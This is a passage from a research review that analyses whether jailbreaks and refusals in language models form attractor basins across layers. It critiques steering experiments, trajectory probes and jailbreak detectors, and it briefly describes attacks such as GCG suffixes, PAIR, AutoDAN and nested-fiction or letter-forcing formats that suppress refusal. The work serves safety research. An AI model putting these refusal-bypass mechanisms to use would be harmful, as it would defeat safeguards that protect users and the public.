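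Identifying those prompts is much harder. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require p to be below about 0.0005. A prompt would pass only with 5 jailbreaks in 5 pushed runs and none in 10 controls, which gives p = 0.0003. Chia and Pan do not give the counts for individual prompts. Even without the correction, the test could miss real effects. If the push raised a prompt's rate of compliance from 10% to 60%, the prompt would pass only about 44% of the time.

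Chia and Pan report a success rate of roughly 9%, but they measured it only on prompts that had already flipped twice. This selection inflates the success rate, though it does not bias the significance test, because the later runs were new. They do not report how many safe prompts they started with. If there were around 850, as in the original labels, the push demonstrably affected about 1% of them.

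Many of the 99 may have been borderline prompts that the push did not affect. If the model complies with a prompt half the time without any push, there is a one in eight chance that the prompt is labeled safe after a single run and then produces jailbreaks in the next two. Chia and Pan also note that GPT-4o's verdicts on ambiguous replies sometimes varied considerably, which would add more such prompts. They suggest repeating the evaluation or requiring several verdicts to agree.

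### The shuffled vector

To test whether the size of the push alone could cause jailbreaks, Chia and Pan shuffled the entries of δ, which changes its direction but not its length. The shuffled vector did not significantly increase jailbreaks on any of the nine prompts. They take this as support for the view that only targeted pushes can induce the transition.

The control shows that the size of the push alone does not reliably reproduce the effect on these prompts. But the comparison favours the targeted vector. Chia and Pan chose the nine prompts because they responded to that vector, and a fairer test would have put the shuffled vector through the same selection from the start. The shuffled test also used five control runs instead of ten. If the model complies in 80% of pushed runs and 20% of controls, the result passes the test with ten controls (p = 0.047) but fails with five (p = 0.10).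 So the shuffled vector could have had the same effect on a prompt as the targeted vector and still failed the test.

A shuffled vector is also unlikely to represent any concept in the model. Comparing δ with other meaningful directions, such as the difference between two topics or two writing styles, would show whether the effect is specific to jailbreaking. It may not be, because *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues) reports that even minor internal perturbations can make safety-trained models respond unsafely.

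### Does a lasting shift show attraction?

Chia and Pan then tested whether the push's effect lasted through the later layers. They projected pushed and unpushed activations with t-SNE and measured how well one axis of the projection separated them. The targeted push produced a clear separation that continued through later layers, while the shuffled push produced very little. They suggest the targeted push may have moved the model into "a stable and sustained altered representational state".

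But a shift can last without an attractor, because a change to the residual stream at layer 9 stays there unless later layers cancel it. Much the same is true if Chia and Pan changed only the rescaled copy that feeds the layer's multilayer perceptron, rather than the stream itself, because the perceptron's altered output also goes into the stream.

The difference between the two vectors is more informative, because the residual stream would carry a shuffled push forward too. Later layers may have amplified the targeted push, which we would expect in any model that uses this direction to decide whether to refuse. Or they may have damped the shuffled push, which would be a sign of recovery. The t-SNE measure cannot distinguish these possibilities because it does not preserve distances. The number of independent observations is also unclear. Chia and Pan set t-SNE's perplexity, roughly the number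 of neighbours it considers for each point, to 30. Nine prompts with and without the push give only 18 points, too few for that setting, so if they used only those prompts, they must have taken several vectors from each.

Chia and Pan compared pushed activations only with unpushed ones, so their results don't show where the pushed activations ended up. The most useful comparison would have been with activations from successful jailbreak prompts. If the jailbroken state is an attractor, pushed activations should move closer to these as they pass through the layers.

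### What the four tests would need

The study provides little evidence on convergence. Clusters at one layer do not show that activations moved closer together to form them, and all the prompts came from one collection and asked about one domain. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, offer better evidence that different jailbreaks have something in common. They extracted a vector from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make other, semantically dissimilar classes less effective. This suggests a shared mechanism, but the activations of jailbreaks that share a direction can still end up far apart.

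Chia and Pan did not run the recovery test, which requires measuring whether later layers shrink a small push. They also could not apply the threshold test, because they report neither the value of α nor results for different values. Kuang, Ismail and colleagues come closer to the threshold test, the weakest of the four, in *LSMAS (LLM Security Modeling via Activation Steering)*. They vary the steering strength in small steps, use the logit lens to track the model's bias, and look for tipping points.

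Chia and Pan pushed safe prompts towards the jailbroken state but did not push jailbroken prompts towards the safe state, so they could not test capture, which requires both. The escape version of the hypothesis, in which only refusal has a basin, would fit their results equally well.

The researchers warn that δ may be specific to cybersecurity, describe the effect as small, and call for tests on other architectures. They expect smaller models to respond more strongly because those models' representations are more constrained.

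### Later work on attractors in the same model

No one appears to have published a replication. The closest later work addresses a different question. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) study topics and tasks, mainly in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They found that prompts about the same fictional world have similar activations at layer 24 even when they share almost no keywords. Prompts about programming languages grouped at layer 19, and prompts about books at layer 18. Chytas and Singh propose that the layers act as contractions, maps that bring points closer together, and that each concept has its own attractor.

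Their evidence has some of the same gaps. They usually estimate an attractor by averaging the activations of a concept's prompts, but any set of vectors has an average, whether or not anything attracts them to it. They also show that repeatedly applying a simple contraction can approximate the path from the first layer to the cluster, but they fit a separate contraction for each concept, while the model sends every prompt through the same layers. A contraction has only one fixed point, so the fitted maps cannot explain how one set of layers could send different concepts to different attractors.

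## Do language models have basins across their layers at all?

A refusal basin would be a special case of layers pulling activations together. If layers never do this when a model reads ordinary text, they are unlikely to do it when the model reads a jailbreak. Chytas and Singh assumed this pull exists and fitted contractions to it. Other researchers have looked for it directly, either by moving an activation and observing how later layers change it, or by calculating how each layer stretches and shrinks small differences between activations.

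### Teleported activations

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, made the most literal attempt at a recovery test. For 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text, they recorded the last token's vector at two points in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and ran a single principal component analysis on all the vectors. In the plane of the first two components, the passages follow much the same curved path from the first layer to the last. The researchers laid a grid over this plane, typically ten points by ten, and converted each grid point back into a full vector of 4,096 numbers. They "teleported" the model to that point by replacing the real vector with the new one at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31.

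Activations moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 largely came back towards the undisturbed path. Those moved at layer 0 scattered and often ended up far from it, and those moved at layer 31 recovered even less. The recovery appears only in plots, so we don't know how much of the displacement remained.

The failures at layers 0 and 31 are weak evidence about basins. Layer 31 is the last layer, so there is almost no computation left in which to recover. The vectors inserted at layer 0 were probably unlike any that normally occur there. Each grid point starts from the average over all depths, and vectors get longer with depth, so this average is likely to be much longer than a real vector at layer 0.

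The recoveries in the middle are hard to interpret. A grid point fixes two coordinates and sets the rest to their average, so the new vector loses nearly all the information the old one held about the text. The researchers also judged recovery by the same two coordinates. A vector could return to the path in the plot and still be wrong in the other 4,094 dimensions, where the difference between refusing and complying could easily lie. If they replaced only the last token's vector, attention could also have restored information to it from earlier tokens, which would produce a recovery without an attractor.

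The undisturbed path came from a single prompt, the film quote "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that," which the model read as input. Since most passages follow nearly the same path in this plane, one prompt cannot show whether the activations returned to the path of that prompt or to the path of text in general. Showing two basins requires two destinations, so an experiment with two very different prompts, each teleported towards the other, would have been much more informative.

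The conclusion also doesn't match the results. Fernando and Guitchounts locate the attractor-like dynamics in the "lower layers" and write that self-correction is most robust there. But layer 0 recovered badly, and layer 23, which recovered well, is almost three quarters of the way up. They may mean that layer 7 did better than layer 23, but a reader can't check this without numbers for each layer. "Middle layers" would fit their description better. They acknowledge that teleporting may not show how a model responds to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from other inputs.

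### Flat, then a jump, then flat

An earlier study had already swapped in activations from other inputs. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and saved the last token's vector after the first layer of each. Call these vectors A and B. They then ran the first prompt again with a blend of the two in place of A, and measured how far the result moved:

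d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

F runs the remaining layers on the first prompt and returns the last token's vector after the final layer. At α = 0 the vector A is unchanged, and at α = 1 B has fully replaced it. The researchers computed d at 50 values of α and divided by d(1), so that every curve ends at 1.

If the layers were linear, this curve would be a straight line, because going a fifth of the way from A to B would move the result a fifth of the way. In untrained models, the curve was nearly straight. In trained models, the curve for two unrelated prompts was flat at first, jumped somewhere in the middle and then was flat again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions.

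For example, Janiak and colleagues used "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". Qwen2-0.5B predicts "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second, and its curve had the flat-jump-flat shape. For a sentence about a dusty book that ended in either "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight. They take this to mean that the two endings share a region. That may be right, but a network without regions would also produce a straight line.

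They repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token extracts from English books, in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models. It also grew steeper during training, though this levelled off sooner in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion one. So models learn these regions. The regions are also coarse, because the blend usually crosses one boundary on the way from one prompt to the other, while hundreds or thousands of individual gates inside the network switch on or off.

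The pattern also appeared in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Janiak and colleagues do not explain this exception.

This experiment can't be applied to jailbreaks unchanged. After one layer, the last token's vector probably still reflects mainly which token it is, so the regions may largely correspond to words. Because the last template token is the same for every prompt, the blend would have to start in a middle layer. The nearest evidence is a check after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B, where the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump.

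### A plateau without convergence

A single layer can produce a flat stretch by computing a discrete result and outputting it with large magnitude, so a flat stretch alone doesn't show that the later layers have drawn nearby activations together.

Suppose the state is a single number, with A at −1 and B at 1. One layer adds 50 if the number is positive and subtracts 50 if it is negative, so A ends at −51 and B at 51. A state that starts at −0.6, a fifth of the way from A to B, ends at −50.6, still 0.4 away from A. But A and B are now 102 apart, so 0.4 is tiny by comparison, and the plotted curve would look flat except for a sharp jump in the middle. Dividing by vector length would also hide the fact that the distance hasn't changed, so only the plain distance shows that nothing converged.

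The 0.4 would disappear in a real basin, but in this example it stays in the residual stream, where a later layer could still use it.

Janiak and colleagues plot the distance relative to d(1), so their curves fit this one-step model about as well as they fit the cubic map. The curves do rule out layers that respond in proportion to a push. The team measured the final vector before the model turns it into probabilities, so the softmax cannot have produced the jump. For three pairs of prompts, the logit difference between the two most likely next words followed a similar curve. These results are decent evidence on the threshold test for ordinary text, but they don't settle whether activations recover.

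Finlayson and colleagues come closer to showing recovery. They made synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and put them into the model at various layers. In Llama, real activations become moderately longer at each layer, but the synthetic ones shrank at many layers. Shrinking rarely happens by chance in so many dimensions, because the layer has to add a vector that points against the existing one. After passing through more layers, the synthetic activations began to grow at nearly the same rate as real ones. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the model had moved them to a more natural region.

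That reading is plausible, and it suggests some kind of correction. But two vectors can grow at the same rate while pointing in quite different directions. A direct measurement would track how the distance between a synthetic activation and the nearest real ones changes across layers.

The same researchers also found boundaries between real activations. When they drew a circle through two real activations and sent points on it through several layers, the output changed fastest somewhere between the two. There was usually no such barrier between two synthetic activations. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.996, depending on the model. (AUROC is the probability here that a random real pair has a higher barrier than a random synthetic pair, so 0.5 is guessing.) In some of their experiments they removed the preceding text, so attention could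 not have refilled the activations from it.

A pull towards natural activations would not determine whether a model refuses or complies, because real text produces both kinds of activation. It may matter more for steering, which can push activations to values that no text would produce.

### Some pushes get through sooner

Models are more robust in some directions than in others. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) starts with a theoretical argument for why they should be. Researchers commonly assume that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions would then overlap slightly, and each active feature would create some noise along the others. To compute reliably, the layers would have to suppress this noise while still responding to real features.

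To test this, the researchers rotated the residual stream vector at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had almost no effect, and the researchers call this range an activation plateau. They recorded the angle at which the effect first passed a threshold. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, from the family in which Janiak and colleagues had not seen the pattern. The two methods differ in several ways, and it is unclear which difference explains the different results.

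They then compared pushes along one direction with pushes along a mixture of two. Let t₁ and t₂ be the pushes needed to leave the plateau along each direction alone. If a mixture leaves it when its two parts are s₁ and s₂, the results fit

(s₁/t₁)^p + (s₂/t₂)^p = 1

With p = 2 this is an ellipse, and only the overall size of the push matters once each direction has its own scale. With a larger p, a mixture has to go further than a pure push. As p grows without limit the curve becomes a square, where each direction has its own threshold and ignores the other. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives a required push of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the pure one:

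| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Median p | Extra push needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into components | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Directions found by searching for the largest effect on later layers | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.02 | 0.3% |
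| Random directions | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The effect is small but consistent. The mean exponent p for differences between matched prompts stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the layers, text and measure and tested six models. When they gradually rotated these directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to 2. The true effect may be larger, since a difference between means is only an estimate of a feature's direction. In a small artificial network whose features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and about 2.3–2.6 for somewhat inaccurate ones.

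The exponent compares directions with their mixtures and does not measure how sensitive a model is to any one direction. In the plotted example, however, the plateaus were also weaker along the meaningful directions. At every angle, pushes along a wealth direction and a gender direction had a larger effect than pushes along random directions for at least 63% of the texts.

These experiments concern things like languages, sentiment and verb tense, so applying them to refusal is an inference. The refusal direction is also a difference between two means. If it behaves like the others, later layers would smooth out a random push but respond to one of the same size along the refusal direction. This is another reason not to run the recovery test with random pushes alone. The inference may not hold, because the experiments pushed activations at layer 2, probably before a model has computed whether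 a request is harmful.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that the plateaus could come from something other than error correction, such as broad basins of attraction or a mechanism that returns activations to a lower-dimensional surface on which real ones lie. Their measurements do not distinguish between these explanations.

### How layers treat small differences

Layer Jacobians can measure contraction even without a plateau, and Fernando and Guitchounts computed them in their 2026 work on residual stream spectra. An eigenvalue of a Jacobian is the factor by which the layer rescales a small push along a particular direction, and values larger than 1 in size mean the push grows. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which means the layer also rotates the push within a plane.

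In layers 5 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, only 17–30% of the eigenvalues had a magnitude above 1, so most small pushes in the middle of the network seem to shrink. (An appendix gives a range of 33–61% without specifying the layers.) This fits the recoveries after teleporting at layers 7 and 15. It fits layer 23 less well, because the spread of eigenvalues widens again in the late layers.

But eigenvalues smaller than 1 do not guarantee recovery. The map that sends (x, y) to (0.5x + 4y, 0.5y) has two eigenvalues of 0.5, yet it turns a push of (0, 1) into (4, 0.5). It takes six applications for the push to become shorter than it was at the start. Early and middle layers in these models have a good deal of this lopsided structure, and because every layer is different, the push is not guaranteed to ever shrink.

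The eigenvalues are also those of a Jacobian averaged over 1,000 texts. Averaging can produce contraction that doesn't occur for any single text. If a layer rotates pushes by 60° for one text and by −60° for another, each rotation preserves their length, but the average of the two maps halves it.

Across all of Llama's layers, activations funnel into about seven effective directions, mostly as a result of training. In OLMo 3 7B, the number of effective directions fell from about 326 before training to about 42 at the end of pretraining. Since the funnel applies to all prompts, it doesn't sort them into separate basins. A push along the refusal direction would persist or grow if that direction feeds into one of the surviving ones.

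### Few places to rest

Mudarisov and colleagues searched simplified versions of two GPT-2 and two Pythia models for critical directions, where the residual stream would stop turning, and found mostly saddles. Their paper gives two counts of candidates for these models, one of 140 and one of 111. The count of 111 includes 91 saddle-like candidates, 11 repelling and 9 attracting. In both counts, more than four in five candidates are saddle-like.

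The researchers did not refine the candidates into exact solutions, and they say the labels are local descriptions that shouldn't be read as claims about stability. All four models have at most about 1.4 billion parameters.

The counts are also weaker evidence against the basin hypothesis than they seem. A critical direction is attracting only if pushes shrink in every dimension around it, and the smallest GPT-2 model has 768 dimensions. If pushes shrank in each dimension with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, fewer than one critical direction in 2,000 would be attracting. A saddle may therefore keep an activation nearby after nearly any push, through all of the model's layers. However, the counts do make an attractor in the textbook sense unlikely.

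Adding the multilayer perceptron to the simplified models made attractors even rarer. With attention alone, 15 of 100 candidates were attracting, compared with 8 of 140 with both components. Finlayson and colleagues attribute error correction mainly to the perceptrons. The two findings are compatible because a layer can squeeze neighbouring activations together while moving the whole group elsewhere, so the activations would converge on one another without settling at any point.

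### A layerwise basin for hallucinations

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, define a basin in a way that allows for such movement. They are interested in hallucinations, fluent answers that are false. For each layer ℓ, they average the activations for 1,000 uninformative inputs, such as the single word "The", to get a reference state μ(ℓ). A hallucination basin is a ball around this state with two properties. Paths that enter it stay inside in later layers, and activations inside it produce the same output whatever the input was. The centre may be different at every layer. Paths stay trapped if each layer f satisfies

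‖f(h) − μ(ℓ+1)‖ ≤ a‖h − μ(ℓ)‖, with a < 1

for every h in the ball. This is stricter than the definition that Finlayson and colleagues use, and it is close to what a jailbreak basin would have to be.

The proof that such basins form in transformers assumes much of what it needs to show. It bounds a by L(1 + L_A + L_F), where L_A and L_F limit how strongly attention and the perceptron respond to a change, and L is a factor below 1 for a normalisation step. If L is 0.9 and L_A and L_F are each 0.2, the bound is 1.26, and the argument fails because the bound is not below 1. The proof also applies the normalisation after the layer's output is added to the stream. Llama models normalise only the copy of the stream used as input to each part of the layer, so the stream itself is never normalised in that way.

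The experiments mostly measure how separable classes of activations are, not whether activations converge. Cherukuri and Varshney computed the mean activation for true answers and the mean for hallucinated ones, then tested how well distances to these two means distinguish new examples. For Llama-3.2-1B, the AUROC was 0.98 on one set of factual questions and 0.68 on summaries. They report a basin in the first case and none in the second, and across their results, whether they report a basin seems to depend mainly on how separable the classes are. Like Chia and Pan's clusters, separability is not evidence of convergence. On another question set, the same model separated the classes perfectly after its first layer, too early for convergence across layers to be the cause. The prompt templates for these questions include the answer, so the text alone may explain the separation.

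The theory predicts clear basins for questions with one right answer and overlapping basins for common misconceptions. The small models roughly follow this pattern, but the two larger ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, reverse it. Llama scored 0.57 on the factual questions, which counts as no basin, and 0.94 on misconceptions. Mistral scored 0.70 and 0.94.

Cherukuri and Varshney also steered activations for true answers towards the mean for hallucinated answers. This raised the probability of hallucination more than steering in a random direction did. However, this probability came from a classifier trained on activations, and moving an activation towards the mean of a class naturally makes such a classifier favour that class. They also steered on only five prompts. For one model at its best layer, they plotted how often paths leave a basin after entering it. A plot of a single layer can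 only describe movement from one generated token to the next, so they did not measure the trapping across layers in their definition.

### The one test on refusal

Finlayson and colleagues appear to be the only ones who have looked for such basins in refusal. They computed a refusal direction for Llama 3 8B Instruct at the token that ends the user's message. Then, at every token of a reply to a harmless request, they mapped how strongly the layers spread activations apart along that direction. Each token's activation lay in a basin, and many tokens also had a second, shallower basin. Activations from refusals fell into one of the two, and activations from compliant replies fell into the other. Moving the activation into the refusal basin at a single token made the model refuse a harmless request, whereas Arditi and colleagues had added their direction at every token.

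This makes it likely that refusal has boundaries like those between other kinds of text. It is weaker evidence of attraction, since these are basins only in the relative sense. The push also went from compliance to refusal, while a jailbreak goes the other way. If refusal were the deeper basin, leaving it would take a larger push than entering it.

No one seems to have repeated the teleporting experiment, the interpolation or the measurement of the exponent with refused and jailbroken requests. The interpolation would be the easiest to adapt. Researchers could blend the vectors of a plainly worded request and a jailbreak carrying the same request at the last template token in a middle layer, then record the plain distances at every later layer and the final answer. Distances that shrink on both sides of the jump would support the capture version of the hypothesis, while shrinking only on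 the refusing side would support the escape version.

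## What paths do jailbreak prompts take through the layers?

Several teams have recorded the activations of jailbreak prompts layer by layer. Most did not change the activations, so their results bear on the convergence test but not on the recovery test. They usually followed only the column of the grid above the last prompt token, which gives an incomplete view of refusal. Kumar and Ahuja searched for small sets of activations that explain why a jailbreak succeeded. Their method mostly chose tokens of the request in the early layers and relied more on the template tokens in the middle layers. The last column therefore shows information about refusal arriving from other tokens more than it shows that information forming.

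### When refusal words take the lead

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applied the logit lens to 17 refusals of harmful requests, all of which opened with "I'm sorry, but I". At the position where the model writes "sorry", that word first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23 in every reply. This abrupt switch may only reflect the choice of word for a refusal that was determined earlier, since the model has already written "I'm" before this position. It therefore doesn't show that refusal is determined at layer 22.

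Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found a slower build-up. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They then used a tuned lens, which applies a learned correction at each layer, to track the probability of a refusal's opening word at the end of the prompt. This probability rose gradually from around layer 11, and it rose more for questions that the models often refused. The earlier start may be partly due to the lens, since its corrections are trained to predict the model's final output.

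In 2024, Zhou, Yu and colleagues used intermediate layers to explain jailbreaks in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. Later, in *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to compare refused and jailbroken prompts in Llama-2-7b-chat, starting at layer 16 of 32. For harmless prompts, words such as "Sure" ranked highest from about layer 18, and refusal words never appeared. For harmful prompts without a jailbreak, refusal words ranked highest at every layer examined.

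The pattern varied between jailbreaks. DeepInception, which nests the request in layers of fiction, and ReNeLLM, which rewrites it and embeds it in another task, looked much like harmless prompts. Words from the task appeared first, then "Here" or "Sure", and no refusal word appeared at any of these layers. With a suffix optimised by the GCG algorithm, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the top five predictions, and "Sure" clearly led only in the last few layers. With PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, refusal words led from the middle layers to the end.

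An attack can still succeed when refusal words rank highest at the last layer. He and colleagues found that the model sometimes opens with a refusal and then complies anyway, for example with AutoDAN, an attack that evolves persona text. In such cases, the path through the layers at the last prompt token ends in refusal, and the model becomes jailbroken only while writing its response.

The GCG example fits a compliance basin poorly. In the cubic map, a leaning of 0.1 grows to 0.85 in six steps, so a prompt near the boundary should soon fall to one side and the competing word should fade. In the example, the words compete until the last few layers, which looks more like a running sum. But this is only one prompt, and the lens shows only the part of the vector that determines word scores. Lincroft and colleagues also warn that later layers may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked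 word.

### Harmful and harmless neighbours

Researchers have also compared a jailbreak's activations with those of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. He et al. trained probes at every layer of three Llama and two Vicuna models to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They used 200 harmful prompts from the public AdvBench collection and had GPT-4 turn each into a similar harmless one, such as a question about protecting personal information instead of stealing it. In Llama-2-7b, the probes' accuracy on held-out prompts approached 99% after about layer 10.

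They then applied the probes to seven kinds of jailbreak. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. In the last ten, the classification depended on the attack. In Llama-2-7b, the probes still classified DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon (which encrypts the request inside a coding task) as safe, but classified AutoDAN and PAIR as harmful.

He et al. conclude that jailbreaks make the model represent harmful requests as safe. Results from the early layers are weak evidence for this, because the probes are less accurate there and attention has had few layers in which to move information about the request to the last token. The probes were also trained on short, plain prompts, so they may classify a long prompt full of code as safe simply because it is unlike their training data.

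Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, used nearest neighbours instead of a probe. They collected 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer, they ranked all 1,600 by distance from the test prompt's last-token activation and averaged the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones. This average is 5.5 if the ten nearest references are all benign, and 105.5 if 100 malicious references come first, followed by ten benign ones.

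One study plotted, for AutoDAN prompts, the rank of the nearest benign reference minus that of the nearest malicious one. Benign and malicious prompts were not well separated in layers 0 to 9. In layers 16 to 20 the jailbreaks were closer to malicious prompts, and after about layer 22 they drifted towards benign ones. Some jailbreaks crossed between the two groups more than once.

Zhang and colleagues used these rank sequences to detect jailbreaks by training an anomaly detector on benign sequences alone. They tested it on four models and ten attacks, and its AUROC averaged 0.94. It did better than all seven competing detectors in 31 of the 40 model-attack combinations. In Llama-2-7B it caught 95% of GCG jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts and 2% of benign prompts with alarming keywords. When attackers optimised jailbreak prompts against the detector, it still caught 76%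 of those prompts in Llama-2-7B and 85% in Vicuna-7B. Detection was better using only layers 16 to 31 than using only layers 0 to 15.

So jailbreaks take unusual paths, most clearly in the later half of the network. But the detector flags departures from benign paths in any direction. Ranks also discard distances. A jailbreak 100 units from every benign reference and 101 from every malicious one would get the same benign ranks as an ordinary harmless prompt, although it is close to neither group. Two attacks could therefore both "reach the benign region" by this measure and still be far from each other.

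Hoffend (2025) reported a similar rise and fall in an exploratory forum post on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. He wrote 300 sets of three prompts: a base prompt, a variant meant to be harmful or adversarial, and a paraphrase of the base. His signal at each layer is

S = D(base, variant) − D(base, paraphrase)

where D is the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. For plain harmful variants, the signal peaked at layers 75 to 77 and fell by 6–13% before the output. For the 60 jailbreak sets, it peaked at layer 66 and fell by 51%.

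One possible explanation, which Hoffend suggests along with several others, is that the model recognises the jailbreak and later layers override this recognition. In his examples of plain harmful sets, the base is harmless and the variant is harmful. In his example of a jailbreak set, however, both make the same illicit request, and only the variant has a jailbreak wrapper. If the other jailbreak sets follow this design, the signal measures the effect of the wrapper, and its fall means that wrapped and unwrapped requests become more alike. That could happen just because the model is about to refuse both. Hoffend also took his measurements after forcing the model to begin its reply with a space, so his layer numbers describe a different column from the one in the other studies.

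### Towards the harmful cluster or the harmless one?

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes movement in the opposite direction. The researchers used PCA to plot activations from layers 5, 10 and 15 of Llama-2-7b-chat, with 150 prompts in each category. Successful jailbreaks lay between the harmful and harmless prompts at layer 5, moved towards the harmful ones at layer 10 and overlapped with them at layer 15. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks gradually steer the model from a safe region to an unsafe one.

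The plots are weak evidence for this. Wagle and colleagues do not give the token position or measure any distances. Their main experiment produced 4 successful jailbreaks from 30 attempts and a larger one produced 42 from 500, so it is unclear where 150 successes came from. They also explain some jailbreak points near the harmless cluster as failed attacks, although they label that whole group as successful in the plot.

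Most of their paper is about a different kind of path, a chain of features through which one part of the model influences another. Across the 30 attacks, those that changed these chains more in layers 0 to 5 tended to be more successful (r = 0.46, p = 0.01). Extending the analysis to layer 15 reduced the correlation to 0.21, which was not significant. The researchers attribute the drop to the inaccuracy of their simplified version of the model at layers 3 and 5 to 10. But the original analysis also included layers 3 and 5, where that version captured only 21% and 44% of the variance, so the same objection applies to their main result.

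Findings about clusters conflict partly because they come from different token positions. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracked activations during jailbreaks in three models, from the end of the prompt into the reply. The activations often overlapped with the benign region at first, then drifted towards the harmful region as the model wrote.

| Study | Where it looked | Jailbreaks looked more like |
|---|---|---|
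| He and colleagues | Last prompt token, first ten layers | Harmless prompts, for most attacks |
| He and colleagues | Last prompt token, last ten layers | Either, depending on the attack |
| Zhang and colleagues, AutoDAN | Last prompt token, layers 16 to 20 | Harmful prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues, AutoDAN | Last prompt token, after about layer 22 | Harmless prompts |
| Wagle and colleagues | Position not given, layer 15 | Harmful prompts |
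| *TrajGuard* | End of the prompt | Harmless prompts, often |
| *TrajGuard* | During the reply | Harmful content |

Layer depth explains more of the difference. Wagle and colleagues stopped at layer 15, just before the layers where Zhang and colleagues found AutoDAN prompts closest to malicious ones. If they had continued past layer 22, they might have seen the jailbreaks move back.

The "harmful" cluster usually consists of plain harmful requests, which the model refuses, so it differs from the harmless cluster in both content and outcome. A successful jailbreak has harmful content but isn't refused, so which cluster it resembles at a given layer depends on whether the difference in content or the difference in outcome is larger there.

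For example, suppose each prompt has two coordinates, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Plain harmful prompts are at (1, 1), harmless ones at (0, 0), and a successful jailbreak at (1, 0), which is 1 unit from each. If a middle layer doubles the harmfulness coordinate, the harmful prompts move to (2, 1) and the jailbreak to (2, 0), so the jailbreak is 1 unit from the harmful prompts and 2 from the harmless ones. If a late layer doubles the refusal coordinate instead, the harmful prompts are at (1, 2) and the jailbreak is at (1, 0), so the jailbreak is 2 units from the harmful prompts and 1 from the harmless ones. The jailbreak seems to have moved from the harmful cluster to the harmless one, but the model has represented it as harmful and not refused throughout.

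This would explain most of the entries in the table without invoking an attractor. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. To test this explanation, researchers would need to plot the two on separate axes at every layer.

### Jailbreaks also look different

Jailbreak prompts differ from plain requests in length, layout and style, and any of these could change an activation's path. Format can have a large effect on refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge to make open-ended versions. Llama-3.1-8B refused some of the open-ended questions in most of its ten attempts but almost never refused them as multiple choice.

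At layer 11, the open-ended versions of these often-refused questions had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions had a similarity of only 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 of benign prompts. The content was the same and undisguised in both versions. The drop came mainly from the instruction to answer with a letter.

A prompt's format can therefore be a confound in one study and the cause of a jailbreak in another. Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to choosing an answer letter. This raised the probability of a refusal word from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off random heads in the same layers changed it little. The result suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, though the effect is small and was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

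Most of the trajectory studies cannot separate the effect of a prompt's format from the effect of jailbreaking. Hoffend did not test benign prompts in jailbreak format, and calls such a test the critical next step. Zhang and colleagues tested their detector on benign prompts with words like "bomb", which controls for vocabulary but not for the long stories, personas and strange suffixes of jailbreaks. Some of the detector's success may come from recognising these features.

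The missing comparison needs four kinds of prompt: harmful and harmless requests, each both plain and wrapped. At any layer, one can then calculate

E = [h(harmful, wrapped) − h(harmful, plain)] − [h(harmless, wrapped) − h(harmless, plain)]

If E is close to zero, the wrapper moves every request in the same way, and we can learn little about harm from the path. The wrapper may still defeat refusal, as the multiple-choice format did. Finding out what makes a jailbreak succeed also requires comparing successful and failed attacks in the same format.

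*CodeMimicry* (2026) makes this further comparison for jailbreaks written as code. It uses t-SNE to plot 50 successful jailbreaks, 50 failed ones and 50 benign code prompts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the failed ones form an isolated cluster from layer 16 onward. Because all three groups are code, this is more convincing than a comparison with plain requests, though t-SNE cannot show how far apart the groups are. The isolation of the failed jailbreaks fits the escape version of the hypothesis better than the capture version.

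### A step without a starting point

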